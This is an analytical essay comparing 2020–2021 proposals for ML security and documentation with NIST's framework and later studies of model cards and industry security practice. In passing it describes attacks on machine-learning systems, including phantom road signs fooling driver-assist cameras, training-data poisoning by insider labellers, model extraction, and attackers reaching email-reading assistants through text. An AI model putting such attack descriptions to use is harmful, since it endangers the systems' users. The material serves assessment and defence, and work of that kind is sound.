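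Travers and colleagues also ask for the risk to a model to be distinguished from the risk to the whole system. They don't give a detailed example, but the institute's January 2021 report contains a good one. Researchers inserted a few frames showing a road sign into a video on a billboard. A phantom sign that appeared for 0.42 seconds was enough to fool Tesla's Autopilot, and 0.125 seconds was enough for a Mobileye system. Other specialists replied that cars with greater autonomy also use lidar, which measures distances with laser light and would not be affected. The same weakness in a camera model can therefore be dangerous in one car and harmless in another, and a score for the model alone would not show the difference.

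Travers and colleagues also want organisations to evaluate security and the other attributes continuously, "rather than as static gates/checkpoints". The pass signals that Gupta and Galinkin had proposed a year earlier could fit this 2021 advice, depending on how often the checks run. A single pass just before deployment is a static gate. Continuous integration repeats its tests after every change to the code, which is closer to what the group wants but still not enough, because an attacker can invent a new method while the code stays the same. A badge would fit the advice if someone kept adding new attacks to the tests, reran them on models already in use, and let the badge turn red when a model failed.

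The group is inconsistent on this point. It also asks NIST for a checklist of common biases and security issues, and for a classification inspired by FIPS 140, the US government standard under which laboratories test and certify encryption products. That kind of certification is a pass-or-fail requirement. The group's nine members had different backgrounds and may have wanted different things, or they may have expected organisations to use both approaches.

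In their 2020 paper, Gupta and Galinkin let a model's builder report its own results. Travers and colleagues see a conflict of interest when a vendor assesses its own product, and want outside assessors. They warn that outside assessors can fail too, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose products they rated.

They also want penalties, modeled on the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. They observe that Europe had had privacy laws for computer systems since at least 1978, but that the large fines brought a major change. They propose that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the US, enforce the NIST framework.

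### What NIST published

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of the framework NIST released in 2023, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness. It defines a secure system as one that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, and names adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or data as common concerns.

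In this scheme, NIST makes "valid and reliable" the foundation, not security. The term means that a system does what its users need and keeps doing it under the expected conditions. NIST does recognise a concern that relates to all the others, as the AI Village had asked, but it chose accountability and transparency for this role. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for any sector, which also differs from the group's requests.

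| Subject | AI Village's advice (2021) | NIST's framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Base of trustworthiness | Security | Validity and reliability |
| Concern that relates to all others | Security | Accountability and transparency |
| Compliance | Penalties, enforced by agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission | Voluntary |
| Scope | General framework with guidance for each industry | Any sector and any use |
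| Deployed systems | Continuous evaluation | Ongoing testing or monitoring |

NIST says on its page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that it is revising the framework, and that the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST has also drafted a separate document on security, the Cyber AI Profile, open for comments until 30 January 2026. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI.

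### Is security foundational?

The argument for the AI Village's view is that a system's other good qualities don't last without security. Suppose a bank tests its credit model and finds it equally accurate for men and women. If an outsider can poison the data for the next round of training, next month's model may not be. Likewise, the bank can't keep a promise to protect customers' privacy if anyone can extract their records through the public interface.

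NIST can argue in the same way for its own choice, since a model that misjudges most applicants is useless however well the bank protects it. The same argument applies to transparency, because NIST points out that people can hardly tell whether an opaque system has the other qualities. Showing that security is necessary therefore doesn't show that it should come first, since other qualities can be necessary too. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. On that view, a team should work next on whatever is weakest in its own system, which will sometimes be security.

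Security can also conflict with other values. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), which Gupta's institute summarised in June 2020, points out that security specialists call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, even a peaceful protester or a researcher looking for bias. A facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked demonstrator from a masked bank robber. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, one of the paper's four authors, also led the Microsoft survey.

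Albert and colleagues give examples of attacks that do good. Someone can test whether a facial recognition company trained its model on their photograph, to help decide whether they can sue. A photographer at a protest can alter pictures so that software won't recognise the people in them. If a lender refuses to explain its decisions, extracting its model may be one of the few ways to find out whether race or gender affects them. Defences that stop criminals from using these techniques also prevent these beneficial uses.

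They also describe how such a contest could escalate. Protesters wear masks, so the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing and glasses with patterns that confuse the software, and the state obtains tools that resist those patterns. Eventually the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The authors admit that this may seem far-fetched and don't document a case that went through all the steps. Their examples of useful attacks are stronger evidence, because each relies on a technique that researchers had already developed.

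A supporter of the AI Village's position could reply that society shouldn't depend on security holes to hold companies to account. A protester can test whether a company used their photograph, but an employer could use the same test to find out that someone's record was in a hospital's training data. Outside assessors with proper access could examine a lender's model without attacking it, and the lender could then close the hole. This works where the operator admits assessors or the law forces it to. It doesn't help people whose government uses facial recognition against them, and making that system more secure leaves them worse off.

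Albert and colleagues therefore ask security specialists to find out who will use a system before securing it. They want vendors to turn away customers with poor human rights records and never to help a client defend a system against protesters. They concede that such voluntary rules have done little to stop abuses in the spyware trade. Gupta doesn't discuss this argument in his opening remarks of October 2020 or January 2021. Travers and colleagues call human rights and privacy "non-optional", but they don't say what an engineer should do when securing a system would make those rights harder to defend.

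## How the 2020 diagnosis and remedy compare with later evidence

In *Green Lighting ML*, Gupta and Galinkin claimed that teams fail to document their models because the work is too laborious, that organisations neglect the security of their models, and that automatic checks would help. Later research can partly test these claims. The best evidence concerns documentation, which researchers can count. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine learning models, shows each model's introductory text file under the label "Model Card", so anyone can see which models have one and what it contains.

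### Model cards are common but often thin

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, or 43%, had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. By 2025 the site held 1.86 million models and 67% of them had a card, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg report in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026.

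The complaint that few teams use model cards is therefore out of date, at least for public models. But many cards leave out the parts that matter most for security. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
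| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training sections of model cards often list settings that the builder already has. An engineer who receives the model also needs to know how it performed in tests and where it fails, but few cards include that.

A larger study from July 2026 found similar results. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool that sorts model documentation into standard fields to examine 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool detected documented technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. The true shares are probably higher, because the tool misses some information. It detected a statement of intended use for none of the models, whereas Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found one in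 more than half of the 132 model documents they read by hand.

Chae and colleagues report a much higher figure, with safety information for 376 of their 500 popular models. However, they counted a card under a topic if it contained a single matching keyword. They found that safety sections often contain only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't explain how anyone tested the model. Such a warning won't help an engineer decide whether to hide the model's confidence scores or limit the number of queries.

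Some evidence also supports the idea that knowledge is lost at the hand-off. Bhat and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners, in which missing documentation left teams with hidden assumptions and no record of why their colleagues had made key decisions. These are general problems of building software with machine learning, not specifically security problems.

### Is cost the reason?

Writing a good model card doesn't take very long. For an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or only a short one, taking 40 minutes per card on average. That presumably didn't include running new experiments. Measuring how well a model resists theft or evasion would take far longer, so the time required may still explain why cards lack security results, even if it doesn't explain why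 some models have no card at all.

Differences between companies are harder to explain by the time documentation takes. Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety documentation depended mainly on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A company with the resources to train a large language model has 40 minutes to describe it, so its habits and priorities, or a reluctance to publish weaknesses, seem more likely reasons.

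Among the 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in documentation. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards among the top 100, but they compared these with all cards on the site, including cards for thousands of models that hardly anyone uses. Once a model is fairly popular, having more users doesn't seem to lead its maker to document it better.

Gupta and Galinkin also suspected that readers get little out of such documents. The experiment with the 42 new cards gives some evidence against this. Liang and colleagues compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards. They did the same for 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone, to estimate how downloads would have changed without the cards. Relative to that group, downloads of the models with new cards increased moderately. This suggests that some people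 choose models partly by their cards, although a download doesn't show that anyone read the section on limitations.

The third part of the 2020 hypothesis, that nobody enforces documentation, has held up better. Hugging Face doesn't check what a card contains before publishing a model. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law require developers to disclose safety risks, but according to Chae and colleagues, these duties apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations under the EU act and 10²⁶ under the California law. Chae and colleagues want minimum disclosure requirements for all models, regardless of who made them or how popular they are.

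### Prompts and automatic writing

Bhat and colleagues built a tool close to what Gupta and Galinkin had in mind. DocML lets data scientists write documentation inside the program they already use. Its panel beside the notebook lists the sections of a model card, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. DocML also warns the user about empty sections before exporting the card, and links sections to the code they describe.

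They tested DocML on 16 people, eight of whom had the tool. Everyone received a notebook with a poor model card and had about 40 minutes to choose one model, develop another and improve the documentation. Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if three of the 16 would have written about ethics with or without the tool, all three would end up in the DocML group by chance 10% of the time.

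DocML didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in the card that contradicted the notebook. The eight people with the tool corrected nine errors out of a possible 24, and the eight without it corrected ten. This is a serious limitation for security, because an engineer who trusts a wrong statement about a model may be worse off than one who knows the information is missing.

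Having a language model write the card can also reduce the work. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, did this for 48 models, using the files and papers that came with each. Of the cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The generated text differed most from the human-written cards in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

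Better language models should make fewer mistakes, but they can't supply the result of a security test that nobody ran. The 48 models were also unusually easy cases, because Toma and colleagues had selected them from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only those whose existing card had at least 1,000 words. Research papers were the most useful source for the generated cards, but Erfan and colleagues found a link to a paper for only 13.5% of models. Models without any card probably have less source material, so automatic writing is likely to work least well for the models that most need it.

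Automation has worked well for one narrow purpose, documenting emissions from training. Only 639 cards, 2% of the total, had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those had text from a tool that also trained the model. The tool could record emissions during training and write them into the card without extra work from the developer. This supports Gupta and Galinkin's view that people will document more if tools automate the work, but it depends on the tool being able to measure what needs documenting and on people using it.

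Elsewhere, automatic text seems to have made model cards more common without making them very informative. Laufer and colleagues studied models that developers had adapted from someone else's. On average, an adapted model's card was about half as long as the original's, and around 30% of adapted models had a card with wording such as "automatically generated".

### Do organisations neglect the security of their models?

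Two years after the Microsoft survey of 28 organisations, Kathrin Grosse and others questioned 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 17% said they had seen someone get around an AI system in their work. When asked for details, only five of the 139 (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Many of the other answers were vague or concerned ordinary problems such as data breaches and stolen computing power.

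Three of the five cases were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported the errors doubted that they were deliberate. In the clearer poisoning case, the attackers were insiders. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. A check on the finished model might reveal poor performance, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

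Half of the participants rated the chance of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. Among the security problems that participants named as most pressing, the researchers counted 35 mentions of ordinary security issues, such as controlling access to a system, and 21 of attacks on machine learning.

Respondents also reported which of seven protective measures their organisation had. Organisations had more of them if they had already experienced an incident, expected to become a target, or had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference. Past incidents could have led organisations to add protections, but organisations with better monitoring will also notice more attacks.

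These results can't show whether practice improved after 2020. The Microsoft team interviewed people about whether their organisation secured its machine learning systems at all. Grosse and her co-authors questioned individuals and counted measures, including general ones such as documentation and incident response plans. An organisation could have several of these and still do nothing specific about model theft or poisoning. The sample probably also leaned towards people interested in the subject, since some who declined to take part said they didn't know enough about it.

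Practitioners can have good reasons for low concern about attacks. Many participants dismissed particular attacks because of how their organisation worked. In fourteen answers, participants ruled out poisoning because outsiders had no access to the training data, and some participants weren't worried about attacks on privacy because their data was public anyway. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) supports their reasoning, suggesting that practitioners worry little because companies seldom give outsiders much access to their models. For example, an attacker can't copy a model by querying it if the model only runs inside a factory.

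The 2020 paper treats the lack of protection as a general failure, but this evidence suggests that some of the 22 organisations without protection may have had little to protect against. That is less likely where organisations use assistants that read e-mails and web pages, because an attacker can reach the model through the text without any access to the model itself. The 2022 answers came before such assistants were common, so they are a poor guide to how exposed organisations are now.

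### An automatic score for nearly 98,000 models

Gupta and Galinkin wanted automatic checks that would let people compare systems. The tool used by Erfan and colleagues does this for documentation. It comes from a project of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance and tools for software security, and it produces an AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable record of what a model consists of and where it came from. It then scores how complete the record is, out of 100. For each category, the score is:

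points = weight × (fields present / total fields)

The average results across all the models were:

| Category | Weight | Fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required technical fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata, such as the model's purpose | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Identity and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
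| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The tool deducts a further percentage when too many important fields are missing, which brings the average down to 54.3.

This score needs no manual work and applies the same rules to every model, but it doesn't separate good documentation from bad very well. Half of the models scored between 50.9 and 58.1, and none scored below 46.6. One reason is that every model gets 20 of the 100 points for required fields, which hold technical details such as a serial number and the file format version, even if its maker documented nothing useful.

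Checking whether a field contains text is also a poor way to tell whether it is informative. Almost every record had text in the model description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. A "has a description" badge would have turned green for nearly every record. Erfan and colleagues advise users to look at the individual fields, and want future tools to distinguish real content from placeholders. That would improve the check but make it harder to automate.

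This is only indirect evidence about the checks that Gupta and Galinkin proposed. The score measures documentation, not whether a model can withstand an attack. Erfan and colleagues mention malicious model files as a danger of public repositories, but a complete record doesn't mean that a file is safe to open. They also scored models after publication, so their results don't show whether developers would improve after a low score.

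### Galinkin's 2022 approach

By 2022, Galinkin had moved away from a single check before deployment. He arranged his design reviews, harm modelling and penetration tests in a repeating cycle with planning and incident response, adapted from how companies develop secure software. He points out that engineers rarely prove a program free of faults, because the proof can take more work than writing the program, so they look for likely weaknesses and prepare for the ones they miss.

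One of his examples is a malware detector. A well-known data set for training such detectors records the language of the computer on which each program was built. A model could learn to treat Chinese as a warning sign and block harmless programs and websites used by Chinese speakers. In a design review, the team would ask what inputs the model receives and whether any could cause trouble. In harm modelling, they would consider whom its mistakes might harm. A penetration test could then check how the complete system handles harmless Chinese software, since other components may correct the model's bias or make it worse.

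If the problem still reached users, the team would need a plan for keeping the service running while they found the cause and repaired the damage. Galinkin suggests first checking whether the previous version had the same fault. If a sentencing tool is discriminatory, judges can simply go back to working without it. *Green Lighting ML* has no equivalent step, though a model that passed every test before release could still need one. The cycle can also end with a decision not to use AI at all, which a tool for approving models is unlikely to recommend.

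Galinkin also mentions two tools, Counterfit and PrivacyRaven, that make it easier for security staff to attack a model, and observes that many organisations still don't test their systems. The figure he cites comes from the Microsoft survey, which was already public in early 2020, before either tool came out, so it can't show that organisations ignored the tools or that reducing friction achieves less than he and Gupta had hoped.

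Gupta reports no trial of the cycle and assumes that organisations want to find and repair the harm they cause. He also accepts testing by a company's own staff, although the AI Village letter he had signed the year before called for outside assessors.

*Green Lighting ML* shows little sign of having influenced later work. DocML and the OWASP score resemble parts of its proposal, but the Microsoft team had already suggested similar checks, and people working on the same problem could easily arrive at the same ideas. Gupta cited the paper in his institute's 2021 report, but it is not among the 73 references in Galinkin's 2022 paper.
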